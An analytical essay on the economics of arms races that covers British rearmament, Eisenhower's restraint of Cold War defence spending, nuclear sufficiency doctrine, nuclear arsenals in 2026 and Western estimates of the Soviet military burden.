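Britain limited its rearmament in the mid-1930s because its leaders believed that war was some years off and that Hitler might settle for less than war. These assumptions would have been reasonable about an ordinary rival, but they were wrong about Hitler. Each German move in 1938–39 made them harder to hold, and British spending rose in response. It rose because Chamberlain had revised his estimate of Germany's intentions, not because Britain could afford more, since its taxpayers and gold reserves were no stronger in March 1939 than a year earlier.

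One government that intended to fight could therefore lead its rivals to abandon their limits on military spending as well. British restraint did not slow German rearmament, because Germany was not arming mainly in response to Britain. If Britain had kept to its spending limit, it would only have entered the war weaker. This is an important exception to the argument that a patient country will hold its spending down, because patience is useful only if the rival lets the peacetime competition continue.

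The arms race did not bring either country to total economic mobilization in peacetime. In the last full year of peace, military spending was 17 per cent of output in Germany and under 8 per cent in Britain. The much larger increases came after the fighting began. How far either country would have gone without a war is unknown. German planners were already short of steel and foreign exchange when military spending was about a fifth of output, though cutting consumption more harshly would have freed more resources. Britain's military spending was heading above a tenth of output and still rising quickly when the war began.

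## Eisenhower's long haul and the fear of a garrison state

British ministers in the 1930s tried to outlast a rival who meant to fight soon, whereas American planners after 1949 faced one that might never attack. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb and large armies in Eastern Europe, but nobody in Washington could name a year in which war was likely. A government that expects an attack in three years can spend heavily until then and recover afterwards. A government that can't predict when an attack might come will probably have to repeat this year's spending next year, and perhaps for decades.

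### A build-up with a target date

American officials first planned around a specific date. In April 1950 a group led by Paul Nitze of the State Department gave President Harry Truman a secret report called NSC 68, after the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior cabinet members and advisers. The group expected the Soviet Union to have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, about half of which might reach their targets, and called this a critical date for the United States.

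Nitze's group was optimistic about what the economy could support. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* puts the American military burden at 6 to 7 per cent of GNP, against 13.8 per cent for the Soviet Union. The group thought that in an emergency the United States could devote more than half its resources to arms and foreign aid, five or six times the current share, but did not recommend going that far. The country had 4.75 million unemployed, and the group believed that GNP could soon rise from about $250 billion to $300 billion. If arms took only part of the increase, living standards would not have to fall.

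Truman had not approved the report when North Korea invaded South Korea that June (*The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The war made the build-up possible, and the government tried to pay for it in the way Nitze's group had suggested. In December 1952, Truman explained that he had wanted most of the new arms to come from additional production rather than from civilian factories (Truman Library, 1952).

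The table gives American defence spending for each fiscal year, which then ended in June. The figures count as peacetime burdens even during the Korean War, because the United States was not officially fighting the Soviet Union. The last three rows are rounded because editions of the official figures differ slightly.

| Fiscal year | Military burden (% of GDP) | Defence share of federal spending (%) |
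|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5.0 | 32 |
| 1951 | 7.3 | 51 |
| 1952 | 13.2 | 68 |
| 1953 | 14.1 | 69 |
| 1954 | 13.0 | 70 |
| 1955 | 10.8 | 62 |
| 1956 | 9.9 | 60 |
| 1957 | 10.1 | 59 |
| 1958 | 10.2 | 57 |
| 1959 | about 10 | about 53 |
| 1960 | about 9.5 | about 52 |
| 1961 | about 9.5 | about 51 |

The 1950 figure is lower than the one in NSC 68, probably because Nitze's group defined military spending more broadly. Some accounts also give a much higher figure for 1951. The encyclopedia entry *NSC 68* says the government earmarked $60 billion for defence that year, more than 18 per cent of GNP, but earmarked money is not all spent at once. The government pays for a bomber as the factory builds it, so orders from 1951 were still raising the burden two years later.

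The government borrowed unusually little for the Korean War build-up. Between 1950 and 1953, military spending rose by 9.1 points of GDP. Federal revenue rose by 4.2 points, other federal spending fell by 4.3, and the deficit grew by only 0.6. Tax rates were close to their Second World War peak. In the typical build-up that IMF staff studied, borrowing covered about two-thirds of the increase in military spending.

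### Why Eisenhower wanted to spend less

Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, became president in January 1953 and soon dropped the target date. In his *Radio Address to the American People on the National Security* (Eisenhower, 1953), he said that no one could predict the day of greatest danger and that the country needed a defence it could sustain indefinitely.

Eisenhower thought defense depended on economic growth, because future arms would have to come out of future output and the United States expected to win any general war by mobilizing a bigger economy. Anything that stunted the economy would therefore weaken the armed forces later. The British Treasury had argued much the same before 1939.

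Small damage to growth matters more in a long contest because the loss compounds. If a burden of 14 per cent instead of 10 reduced growth from 3.5 to 3 per cent a year, output would be only 1 per cent lower after two years, but 9 per cent lower after twenty and 18 per cent lower after forty.

This is a real cost, but compounding alone can't justify a smaller arms budget over any period a president is likely to plan for. With these numbers, the country with the lighter burden would need about 70 years before its yearly arms budget overtook the other's. Even if the heavier burden lowered annual growth by a full percentage point, it would need 35 years.

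Eisenhower also thought heavier spending would change the kind of country the United States was. A government that wants more than taxpayers will give must borrow or create money, which raises prices. It then has to fix prices and wages, ration materials and eventually direct workers. Truman had brought in wage and price controls in 1951, and Eisenhower removed them within weeks of taking office. He argued that keeping such controls permanently would destroy the freedom the arms were meant to protect.

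The minutes of the National Security Council (1953) for 7 October show that his advisers disagreed about this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, wanted to do whatever the Soviet threat required, even if it changed the American way of life. George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, replied that a country could stand many things for one year that it could not stand for ten. Eisenhower agreed. He thought Americans would voluntarily make sacrifices for two or three years, but that no eloquence could persuade them to do so indefinitely. He added that the United States could beat the whole world if it was willing to adopt Hitler's system.

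Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, made the best objection. He argued that the American standard of living had never been higher, so it was foolish to insist that the country could spend no more. Nobody at the meeting had figures to refute him. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, complained that the Council was being asked to choose between security and a balanced budget without knowing what security would cost.

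At the end of the month the National Security Council (1953) adopted a compromise, NSC 162/2, which committed the government to meeting the necessary costs of security and trying to balance the budget. The Council admitted that there was no precise level of spending at which an economy suffers serious damage. It also argued for patience because, over time, Soviet leaders might lose their revolutionary zeal and face greater demands from managers and consumers, and so become more willing to negotiate.

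The result was the New Look, a defence policy that relied more on nuclear weapons and air power and less on soldiers. Eisenhower had already assigned almost 60 cents of every defence dollar for 1954 to air power and air defence. He also kept several taxes from falling as scheduled, because he wanted to reduce the deficit before he cut taxes. The burden dropped from 14.1 per cent in 1953 to 9.9 in 1956, though the end of the fighting in Korea would have lowered it somewhat under any president.

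The economy fared better than Eisenhower had feared. Gross federal debt fell from 94 per cent of GDP in 1950 to 61 per cent in 1958, despite budget deficits in most of those years. But the heaviest spending lasted only about three years, roughly as long as Eisenhower thought the public would tolerate it, so this outcome does not prove Wilson right.

### From mobilization to the garrison state

In the radio address, Eisenhower used the term "garrison state" for a country that had devoted itself entirely to military preparation. The political scientist Harold Lasswell had already made the term well known. *The Garrison State* (Lasswell, 1941) described a society in which "specialists on violence", meaning soldiers, have displaced businessmen as the most powerful group. Lasswell considered this future probable but not inevitable, and noted that no country had yet combined military rule with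 modern technology on a lasting basis.

In Lasswell's account, the process starts with bombers, which can kill civilians as easily as soldiers. Everyone is then in danger, and the whole country becomes part of the war effort. The military judges every factory and school by what it adds to fighting power. To run such a country, officers learn the skills of managers and propagandists. They make work compulsory and replace elections with votes that merely display unity. They also limit the production of consumer goods, but even out incomes somewhat to keep up morale.

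If he was right, mobilization could lead to further mobilization. Voters who want cars and houses and a legislature that can refuse a tax are two of the main restraints on military spending, and a garrison state removes both. A country might then take on a much heavier burden than its citizens would have accepted at the start, and it might keep that burden after the original danger had passed.

Lasswell worried mainly about who would rule. Eisenhower had a narrower fear of what permanent economic controls would do to civilians under any ruler. But both thought a society could lose its freedom by preparing for war, even if it never fought one.

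The same fear could support a large military role abroad. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* recounts that opponents of intervention in the world wars had warned that it would militarize the United States. Supporters replied that a German conquest of Europe would do so more surely, because the country would then have to defend itself alone. Eisenhower similarly argued at the October meeting that if the communists gained control of Western Europe, the United States would have to spend many more billions to restore the balance.

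### Explanations for the limit

Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) gives most of the credit to American distrust of state power. He studies how the government obtained money, soldiers, weapons, research and industrial capacity between 1945 and about 1961. He argues that in each case, serious proposals for a stronger state and a greater effort failed. The division of power between president and Congress made it hard to create strong central agencies. Officials also believed in limited government, so they often restrained their own power.

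The October minutes offer some support for both parts of this explanation. When his advisers discussed higher taxes, Eisenhower asked, to general laughter, whether anyone wanted to argue for them with Representative Reed, who headed the House tax committee. Eisenhower also made the strongest case at that meeting against a larger state, even though he would have run it.

But distrust of the state had not stopped the military burden from nearly tripling within three years of the start of the Korean War. Such distrust may limit how long a country will carry a heavy burden more than it limits how high the burden can rise in an emergency. Germany's 1913 levy fits this pattern.

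American restraint can also be explained without a special American attitude to the state. Any patient government might limit its military effort in a contest with no end date, especially if it had allies and an ocean separated it from its rival. The political scientist Stephen Krasner credits nuclear weapons, which he thinks let the United States build the world's most formidable armed forces with a weak government. Friedberg replies that nuclear weapons did not determine which strategy the United States chose. It could have chosen several other nuclear strategies that required far more from society, and the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but responded very differently.

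The Soviet comparison is less telling than Friedberg makes it. By the figures in NSC 68, the Soviet burden of 13.8 per cent came to about $9 billion in an economy of $65 billion, while the American burden of 6.5 per cent came to about $16 billion. Soviet soldiers and weapons cost less, so the forces were more equal than the spending. Still, a country with a quarter of its rival's output has to accept a heavier burden to keep up, whatever it believes about the state.

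Another objection is that a garrison state of some kind arose anyway. *A Cross of Iron*, by the historian Michael Hogan, traces how a national security state emerged in the first decade of the Cold War through fights over the draft, science, the defence budget and who would pay, according to Ohio State's summary. The Claremont Review of Books treats his view as the common one among academics, but notes that even Hogan thought the outcome could have been much worse.

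Friedberg and Hogan differ less over the facts than over what to compare them with. A permanent burden of about 10 per cent was a huge change from the 1930s, when the American burden was below 2 per cent, but modest next to what the Joint Chiefs were ready to contemplate. More important for the question of escalation, the burden rose in one jump during a war, fell partway back and then stayed roughly level for years.

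### Sputnik and the Gaither report

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. A month later an expert committee named after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither, warned Eisenhower that American bombers might soon be vulnerable to a surprise attack. It proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, roughly half of it on fallout shelters, and thought the country could afford it. The extra spending, about $9 billion a year, would have raised the burden from 10 per cent to about 12.

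Eisenhower sped up the missile programmes but refused to build the shelters. Defence spending's share of GDP rose only from 10.1 to 10.2 per cent in fiscal 1958, when a recession was also holding down output, and then it fell. Macmillan's *National Defense Spending, 1940–1965* puts defence spending in 1961 at $47 billion, almost 10 per cent of GDP.

Eisenhower made room in the budget for new weapons partly by reducing the number of soldiers. According to SIPRI, the Defense Department spent 76 per cent more on research in 1960 than in 1955, but 13 per cent less on personnel and 4 per cent less in total, adjusted for inflation. Some of this shift came before Sputnik. DBnomics' *National defense* shows military investment rising by about a third in current dollars between 1957 and 1961.

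So the limit held despite strong pressure from experts, the press and the opposition party. But Eisenhower had advantages that another president might have lacked. Few could accuse him of not understanding war, and secret photographs from U-2 spy planes gave him reason to doubt the most alarming estimates of Soviet strength. With less prestige or worse information, he might have accepted more of the Gaither programme. Even then, a burden of 12 per cent would have been lower than the one he inherited.

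### Whether restraint depended on nuclear threats

Critics of the New Look argue that Eisenhower could restrain military spending only because he threatened to answer a Soviet attack with nuclear war, and they are largely right. In NSC 162/2 the Council conceded that Western forces could not stop a full Soviet attack from overrunning Western Europe, and it relied on the threat of massive retaliation to prevent one. If war came, the United States would treat nuclear weapons as no less available than other munitions. Eisenhower told the public in 1953 that three aircraft with modern weapons could almost match the destructive power of the 2,700 planes used in the break-out from Normandy.

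The cost of defending Europe without such threats is hard to estimate. NSC 141, a set of proposals left by Truman's government, gives some idea of the scale. Eisenhower said it would add about $20 billion to spending. Spending that in a single year would have taken about 5 per cent of output and raised the 1953 burden to about 19 per cent. The comparison is rough because NSC 141 was not a plan for doing without nuclear weapons.

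A country that relies on the threat of nuclear war saves money every year that deterrence works, but it risks catastrophe if deterrence fails, and the burden does not measure that risk. The Council foresaw that the saving might not last, because the threat to start a nuclear war would become less useful against small attacks as such a war became more devastating for both sides. The United States would then need other ways to meet those attacks.

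Later events suggest that the country could afford those other ways. President Kennedy's government expanded the non-nuclear forces after 1961 so that it would depend less on early use of nuclear weapons. SIPRI's figures nevertheless put real Defense Department spending in 1965 less than 2 per cent above its 1960 level and still below that of 1955. The economy had grown, so defense took a smaller share of it. The United States still relied on nuclear weapons under the new strategy, but it had reduced that reliance without moving closer to total mobilization.

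## Diminishing returns and the idea of enough

Nuclear weapons could replace soldiers cheaply because the first few hundred would do so much damage. The next few hundred would do much less, since the biggest cities would already be in ruins. If each added weapon achieves less than the one before, a government can eventually stop buying even if its rival keeps buying. In Richardson's terms, the government's reaction coefficient falls to zero. Sufficiency is the doctrine that, beyond some point, more arms add nothing worth their cost.

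### What each further warhead would destroy

In the 1960s the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office calculated how much of the Soviet Union an American retaliation would destroy. Alain Enthoven, who ran the office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published the results in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The table counts only warheads that reach their targets, each with the force of a million tons of TNT, about seventy times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The last column shows the extra deaths per extra warhead in each row.

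| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (million) | Share of population (%) | Industry destroyed (%) | Deaths per added warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15 | 59 | 370,000 |
| 200 | 52 | 21 | 72 | 150,000 |
| 400 | 74 | 30 | 76 | 110,000 |
| 800 | 96 | 39 | 77 | 55,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44 | 77 | 32,500 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47 | 77 | 17,500 |

The curve flattens because the first warheads are aimed at the largest cities and later ones at smaller towns. Soviet industry was more concentrated than the population, so 200 warheads would destroy 72 per cent of industry, and another 1,400 would add only 5 percentage points. American planners of the period generally left out deaths from fire, so the real curve would probably start higher and flatten sooner.

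Officials set the requirement at destroying 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, which would take between 200 and 300 delivered warheads according to the table. The book, as quoted in the *Editorial Note* on it by the State Department's Office of the Historian, describes this figure as a judgement by the defence secretary that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. Nobody had found out what would deter Soviet leaders. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history, and in his view far fewer warheads would be enough.

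Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) later designed a "finite-deterrence" force around warheads a tenth as powerful. Each could still destroy an area holding about 100,000 people in a typical large city, and the force had enough to aim several at every American and Soviet city with more than 50,000 people.

### From Quarles to Gorbachev

Donald Quarles, the secretary of the air force, made an early case for sufficiency in 1956, when critics in Congress were warning that the Soviet Union would soon have more long-range bombers. He answered that past a certain point it did not matter which side had more, because each could devastate the other and neither could destroy the other's force first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *We Must Give Top Priority To Survival* quotes him that year on the aim of convincing an aggressor that "he cannot hope to gain anything by starting a war".

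Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, turned the idea into a rule for budgets. The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), his draft memorandum to President Johnson, defines assured destruction as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a first strike. McNamara wrote that the country had to have this ability whatever it cost, but anything beyond it had to be worth the money.

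The armed services had asked for $50.5 billion for strategic forces over the five years, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. He kept the number of silo-based Minuteman missiles at 1,000 and turned down a new bomber, a new fighter and a large missile defence. The services may have asked for more than they expected to get, so the doctrine did not necessarily save the whole difference. McNamara had also settled on roughly 1,000 Minutemen before he worked out the doctrine, reportedly because he thought Congress would not accept fewer.

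President Nixon adopted the word "sufficiency" in 1969. When reporters asked David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, what it meant, he said that it was a good word to use in a speech. The government did set criteria for sufficiency, but they weakened the idea. One required that the Soviet Union be unable to cause much more death and damage in the United States than it would suffer itself. Because this test was relative, an increase in Soviet forces could make an American force insufficient even if that force could still destroy every Soviet city.

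From 1986 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev argued for "reasonable sufficiency", meaning forces large enough to defend the country but not to launch a major attack. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 soldiers and 10,000 tanks without waiting for the West to do the same. This is the clearest case of a great power acting on the doctrine, though Gorbachev also badly needed to save money.

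### Why the stocks grew far beyond enough

For most of the Cold War the doctrine did not limit the number of weapons. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in 1986, when the world had some 70,000. Many of these were short-range weapons for use against armies, and the table does not cover them. But by the late 1980s each side also had more than 10,000 long-range warheads. That was over 25 times the 400 needed to destroy nearly as much industry as any larger number could.

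Some of the gap was insurance against losses. The table includes only warheads that reach their targets, and a country that expects to be hit first needs more than that. To deliver 400 warheads, it needs 800 if half its force would survive an attack, and 4,000 if only a tenth would. A defence that stops half of the surviving warheads doubles either figure.

The size of this insurance depends on where a country puts its weapons. In late 1966, a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* compared the cost of the land-based Minuteman missile with that of the submarine-launched Polaris. For every thousand pounds of payload that survived a light Soviet attack, Minuteman cost $6.9 million over ten years and Polaris $31.8 million. Under a heavy attack, the cost of Minuteman rose to $62 million, while that of Polaris did not change, because Soviet missiles could not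 target the submarines. A country that relies on submarines therefore pays more at first but can largely ignore growth in its rival's missile force.

Both countries also targeted each other's weapons, and returns against weapons do not diminish as they do against cities. Suppose one warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a missile silo, so two have a 75 per cent chance. A country that wants a 75 per cent chance against each of 1,000 silos needs 2,000 warheads, plus another 200 for every 100 silos its rival adds. The rival, seeing its silos in danger, has reason to build more.

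Planners wanted such a force because, if deterrence failed, every Soviet missile destroyed in its silo might save an American city. McNamara called this aim damage limitation and came to think it was not worth pursuing very far. He argued that the Soviet Union could always keep American deaths above some tens of millions, and could offset each improvement in American protection for much less than the United States had spent on it. The Department of Defense's *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970* similarly found that even a substantially larger missile force would not be highly effective against hardened and dispersed Soviet missiles. It nevertheless went on to consider ways of improving the attack, including a nuclear land mine delivered by missile.

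Missile defences had a similar effect on numbers, even when hardly any existed. In 1966 the Soviet Union was building a small system around Moscow, and American intelligence suspected that another near Leningrad might also be for missile defence. McNamara recommended missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target, as a hedge against a much larger Soviet system, which would have cost the equivalent of $25 billion. Using several smaller warheads also increased the area that could be destroyed, because that area grows more slowly than the force of a blast. Ten small warheads destroy about twice the area of a single warhead ten times as powerful as each of them.

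The large Soviet missile defence system never appeared, and a 1972 treaty restricted such defences on both sides. The United States deployed the new missiles anyway, and the number of its long-range warheads more than doubled over the 1970s. The Soviet Union then fitted several warheads to its own missiles, which put the Minuteman silos in danger.

McNamara admitted in 1967 that the United States had more weapons than it needed. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* he said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He blamed the surplus on uncertainty. When he took office, the government could not rule out a large Soviet build-up, and missiles take years to build, so it built more as insurance. The Soviet build-up then came later and more slowly than it had feared. Yet the balance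 was already heavily in America's favour when he took office. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalls that a leaked air force estimate had convinced the public of a Soviet lead, and that within a few weeks in office he found that the United States was ahead.

In the late 1950s the navy and the air force each had a theory of deterrence that favoured its own budget. Navy leaders argued that a few dozen missile submarines would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, which would have left little for the air force's bombers to do. Air force leaders argued for targeting Soviet weapons, which required many more aircraft and missiles.

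Ordinary politics had the same effect. The Office of the Historian notes that the proposed American missile defence would have covered at most about 50 cities, and that people everywhere else were likely to demand the same protection. McNamara opposed the system, but in the 1967 speech he announced a small version of it. Prestige also mattered. In 1972 Congress asked that no future treaty leave the United States with smaller strategic forces than the Soviet Union, regardless of what those smaller forces could do.

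### What the excess cost

All this took a small share of output. McNamara's budget for strategic forces in fiscal 1966 was $6.4 billion, or about 0.8 per cent of American GDP. If he had given the services everything they wanted, the 1971 budget would have been $11.3 billion, a little over 1 per cent of GDP.

These sums leave out short-range weapons and warhead production. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 study edited by Stephen Schwartz, counts almost everything, including air defence, command systems and the cleanup of contaminated sites. It puts American nuclear spending between 1940 and 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars, or 29 per cent of all military spending. That is roughly 2.5 per cent of output over the period. The excess cost less than this, because even a minimal force needs submarines and crews.

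The Soviet Union spent a larger share of its output on strategic forces. McNamara estimated that the missiles and defences he was hedging against would cost the Soviets $30 billion over five years and raise their strategic spending by about 40 per cent, which implies they were already spending some $15 billion a year. That was perhaps 4 per cent of output in an economy about half the size of the American one. The figure is rough because it values Soviet forces at American costs.

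The bombs accounted for only about 7 per cent of the total in *Atomic Audit*. Most of the money went on the aircraft, missiles and submarines to carry them. Once a government had paid for a missile and a warhead factory, one more warhead cost little, so the expense of a nearly useless one could go unnoticed. Diminishing returns therefore do little to limit the number of cheap weapons. They did more to limit expensive projects such as the large missile defence, where McNamara could show that the Soviet Union would cancel the benefit for less money.

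### When no amount is enough

Each additional weapon adds less when a government wants to deter an attack or survive one. Its success then depends on how many of its weapons would reach their targets. A rival that doubles its own force does not reduce this number unless it can find and destroy the weapons or intercept them.

When the value of weapons depends on how many the other side has, a thousand against a thousand leaves the two sides in the same position as ten thousand against ten thousand. No absolute number is enough, and the value of a small lead depends on how decisive an advantage in weapons is. Battleships before 1914 were mostly weapons of this kind, because their main task was to sink other battleships. Nuclear missiles can also lead to a race in numbers if they are aimed at the other side's missile silos. If they are aimed at cities, additional missiles soon become superfluous.

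A government can also move from one case to the other without changing its aims. If new sensors made submarines easy to find, a country that wanted only to deter would need a larger force, and every addition to its rival's force would matter again.

### Whether the brake holds in 2026

No treaty now limits the three largest nuclear powers, so their arsenals are a test of the doctrine. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles in January 2026, some 130 more than a year earlier. At least part of that rise may not reflect new warheads, since the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), which puts the Russian stockpile at about 4,400, attributes its increase on the previous year largely to a revised estimate. The Bulletin adds that the growth in Russia's short-range weapons that American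 commanders predicted five years ago has not happened so far.

China, for decades the best evidence for sufficiency, has become the exception. It kept at most a few hundred warheads while the superpowers had tens of thousands. It now has around 620, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, and has loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation says the number of warheads has doubled in a decade and cites past estimates that it could reach 1,000 by 2030.

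China may still have an idea of enough despite this growth. If only a tenth of its weapons survived an American first strike, it could retaliate with 20 from a force of 200 or 62 from a force of 620, before any losses to missile defence. A government that wanted only a reliable deterrent might well consider 20 too few. China might also build silos to gain status or to deter American intervention in a war over Taiwan. A halt near 1,000 would be evidence that it wanted only a reliable deterrent, and continued growth toward American and Russian numbers would be evidence against that explanation.

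American missile-defence plans give China and Russia a reason to build more weapons. In May 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a system meant to protect the whole country, partly with interceptors in orbit, and put its cost at $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that month that the orbiting interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years, for a system that could stop only one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea. McNamara's objection applies to a system meant to stop Russian or Chinese missiles, since either country could probably add warheads for much less than the United States would spend to stop them.

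New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump ignored the offer and asked for a treaty that included China. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the Kremlin was still waiting for negotiations in late September. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it and announced no talks on reductions. China refuses such talks because its arsenal is much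 smaller than those of the other two countries.

The United States could quickly expand its deployed arsenal by putting spare warheads on missiles it already has. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which favours a larger force, says this could raise the number on land- and submarine-based missiles from about 1,360 to 2,626. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the land-based missiles could carry at most 800 warheads, compared with the institute's 1,000, and argues that loading them would take a great deal of money, labour and time.

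The case for doing so rests mostly on China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, argued in February that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports. If the United States wants to be able to destroy Chinese silos as well as Russian ones, it would need about 700 more warheads to aim two at each of China's roughly 350 new silos. That is nearly half the total New START allowed. Russia might then respond to an American increase meant for China, so three rivals can become unstable even if any two of them would be stable.

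Even so, nuclear spending is small relative to the economy. The Congressional Budget Office projected in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost an average of $95 billion a year over the following decade, about 0.3 per cent of current GDP. If that spending tripled, it would still be less than 1 per cent of current GDP.

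## The Soviet military burden and whether it exhausted the country

Nuclear weapons alone never came close to exhausting either superpower, but the Soviet Union also paid for several million soldiers, a large navy and garrisons across Eastern Europe. In the mid-1980s the CIA put its total military burden at about 14 per cent of GNP, twice the American share. The Soviet government faced no contested elections, owned the arms factories and published a false defence budget. If voters and taxes keep arms races moderate, the Soviet burden should have risen until the economy collapsed. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so it looks like the best example of a country ruined by an arms race.

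### How the CIA measured the burden

The published Soviet budget was useless as a guide to military spending because the government recorded weapons purchases and military research under other headings, as spending on the national economy. The budget showed 17 to 18 billion roubles for defence in every year of the 1970s and early 1980s, which came to 2.8 per cent of GNP in 1980, according to *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison 2003).

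The CIA therefore ignored the budget and estimated spending from the forces themselves. Its analysts used intelligence to estimate how many soldiers, tanks, missiles and ships the Soviet Union paid for each year, then added up what these would have cost in the United States. The dollar total is a poor measure of the burden, because it values Soviet conscripts at American wages. To estimate the burden, the analysts priced the same forces in roubles, using Soviet prices where they knew them and conversion ratios elsewhere, and divided the total by their own estimate of Soviet GNP.

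In May 1976 the CIA announced that its estimates of rouble prices had been far too low. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, recounts that the estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1970 rose from 29 billion roubles to between 40 and 50 billion, and its share of GNP from under 8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. About 90 per cent of the increase came from better information on prices and costs. Soviet forces were hardly any larger than Washington had believed, but they took up much more of the country's resources because its arms factories were less efficient than the CIA had assumed.

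The old estimate had always been hard to reconcile with the dollar figures. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* describes a "GNP paradox" in which Soviet GNP was about half of American GNP and Soviet military programmes were at least as large, yet the two countries' military burdens were supposedly about equal. This was possible only if the Soviet Union made arms far more cheaply, relative to other goods, than the United States did. The new prices removed much of this supposed advantage.

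Critics had reached a similar conclusion before the CIA did. The US Department of Defense (1975) argued that a military burden of 10 to 20 per cent of GNP was much more likely than the CIA's 6 to 8. The CIA had also obtained a figure of 50 billion roubles for 1970, apparently from inside the Soviet system. It insisted that it would have revised its prices without that figure, but its critics did not believe this.

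### The range of estimates

Most analysts outside the CIA worked from Soviet published statistics. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) took the official defence budget and added parts of other budget headings. William Lee, a former CIA employee, subtracted what civilian users received from the machinery industry's output and treated most of the remainder as arms. This method magnifies errors in the civilian figure. If output is 100 and civilian users take 70, a 5 per cent error in the civilian figure changes the arms estimate by about 12 per cent. Dmitri Steinberg tried to rebuild the national accounts to reveal hidden military flows.

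The table draws mainly on Harrison and Noren. The joint CIA-DIA estimate comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*.

| Estimate | Method | Years covered | Burden (% of GNP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, before 1976 | Count of forces, old rouble prices | early 1970s | 6–8 |
| US Department of Defense, 1975 | Critique of the CIA's method | mid-1970s | 10–20 |
| CIA, 1976 | Count of forces, new rouble prices | 1970–75 | 11–13 |
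| CIA, later estimate | Count of forces | 1980 | 15.2 |
| DIA | Official budget plus parts of other headings | 1980 | 15.5–17.3 |
| Lee | Machinery output left after civilian use | 1980 | 15.0–17.1 |
| Steinberg | Rebuilt national accounts | 1980 | 13.1 |
| SIPRI | Official budget plus additions | 1980 | 7.9 |
| CIA and DIA, 1986 | Joint estimate | early 1980s | 15–17 |
| Soviet budget as first published | Most weapons spending left out | 1980 | 2.8 |
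| Soviet government, on the basis disclosed in 1989 | Weapons at subsidized prices | 1980 | 7.9 |
| Gorbachev's memoirs | None given | 1985 | 20 |
| Steinberg, 1992 | Wide definition, with hidden costs | 1987–88 | 20–21 |
| CIA series reviewed by Noren | Count of forces, 1982 prices | 1960–90 | 14–16 |

The Soviet figures for 1989 are closer to the CIA's than they look, because they leave out large subsidies to arms factories and their suppliers. Harrison reports Steinberg's finding that the weapons bought in 1988 for 34.2 billion roubles really cost 78.9 billion. Adding the missing 44.7 billion to the official 1989 defence total of 77.3 billion raises the burden from under 9 per cent to about 13 per cent.

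The highest figures have weaker support. Harrison says that later disclosures do not support Gorbachev's 20 per cent, and Steinberg's last estimate includes items such as foreign aid that most countries would leave out. Harrison also examines a secret report, dated January 1981, that implies a burden of 22 to 25 per cent in 1980. The economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy in the early 1990s. The report's totals divide into implausibly exact percentages, such as precisely 40 per cent for maintenance and 25 per cent for weapons, and Harrison does not decide whether it is genuine.

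All these figures also depend on the estimated size of the economy. The émigré economist Igor Birman, among others, thought Western experts had overestimated it. If Soviet GNP was a fifth smaller than the CIA believed, an estimated burden of 15 per cent would rise to nearly 19 per cent with no change in the military estimate. A range of 13 to 17 per cent for 1980 is the most defensible, but a burden of about 20 per cent is possible.

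### Three decades at about 15 per cent

The CIA's series in 1982 prices, as Noren presents it, puts the military burden at 24 per cent in 1951, falling to 14 per cent in 1959. The 1951 figure is far above the 13.8 per cent that American officials used in NSC 68 in 1950, probably because of the Korean War and differences in prices and definitions. The burden fell in the 1950s because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent millions of soldiers home while the economy grew quickly. From 1960 to 1990 it stayed between 14 and 16 per cent.

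The joint estimate of 1986 is the best evidence that the burden rose. It shows an increase from 12–14 per cent in the early 1970s to 15–17 per cent in the early 1980s, because military spending grew faster than output. Part of this increase may come from the choice of prices, since Noren's series shows hardly any increase. Even if all of it was real, it was slow. At three percentage points a decade, the burden would have taken another eighty years to reach 40 per cent.

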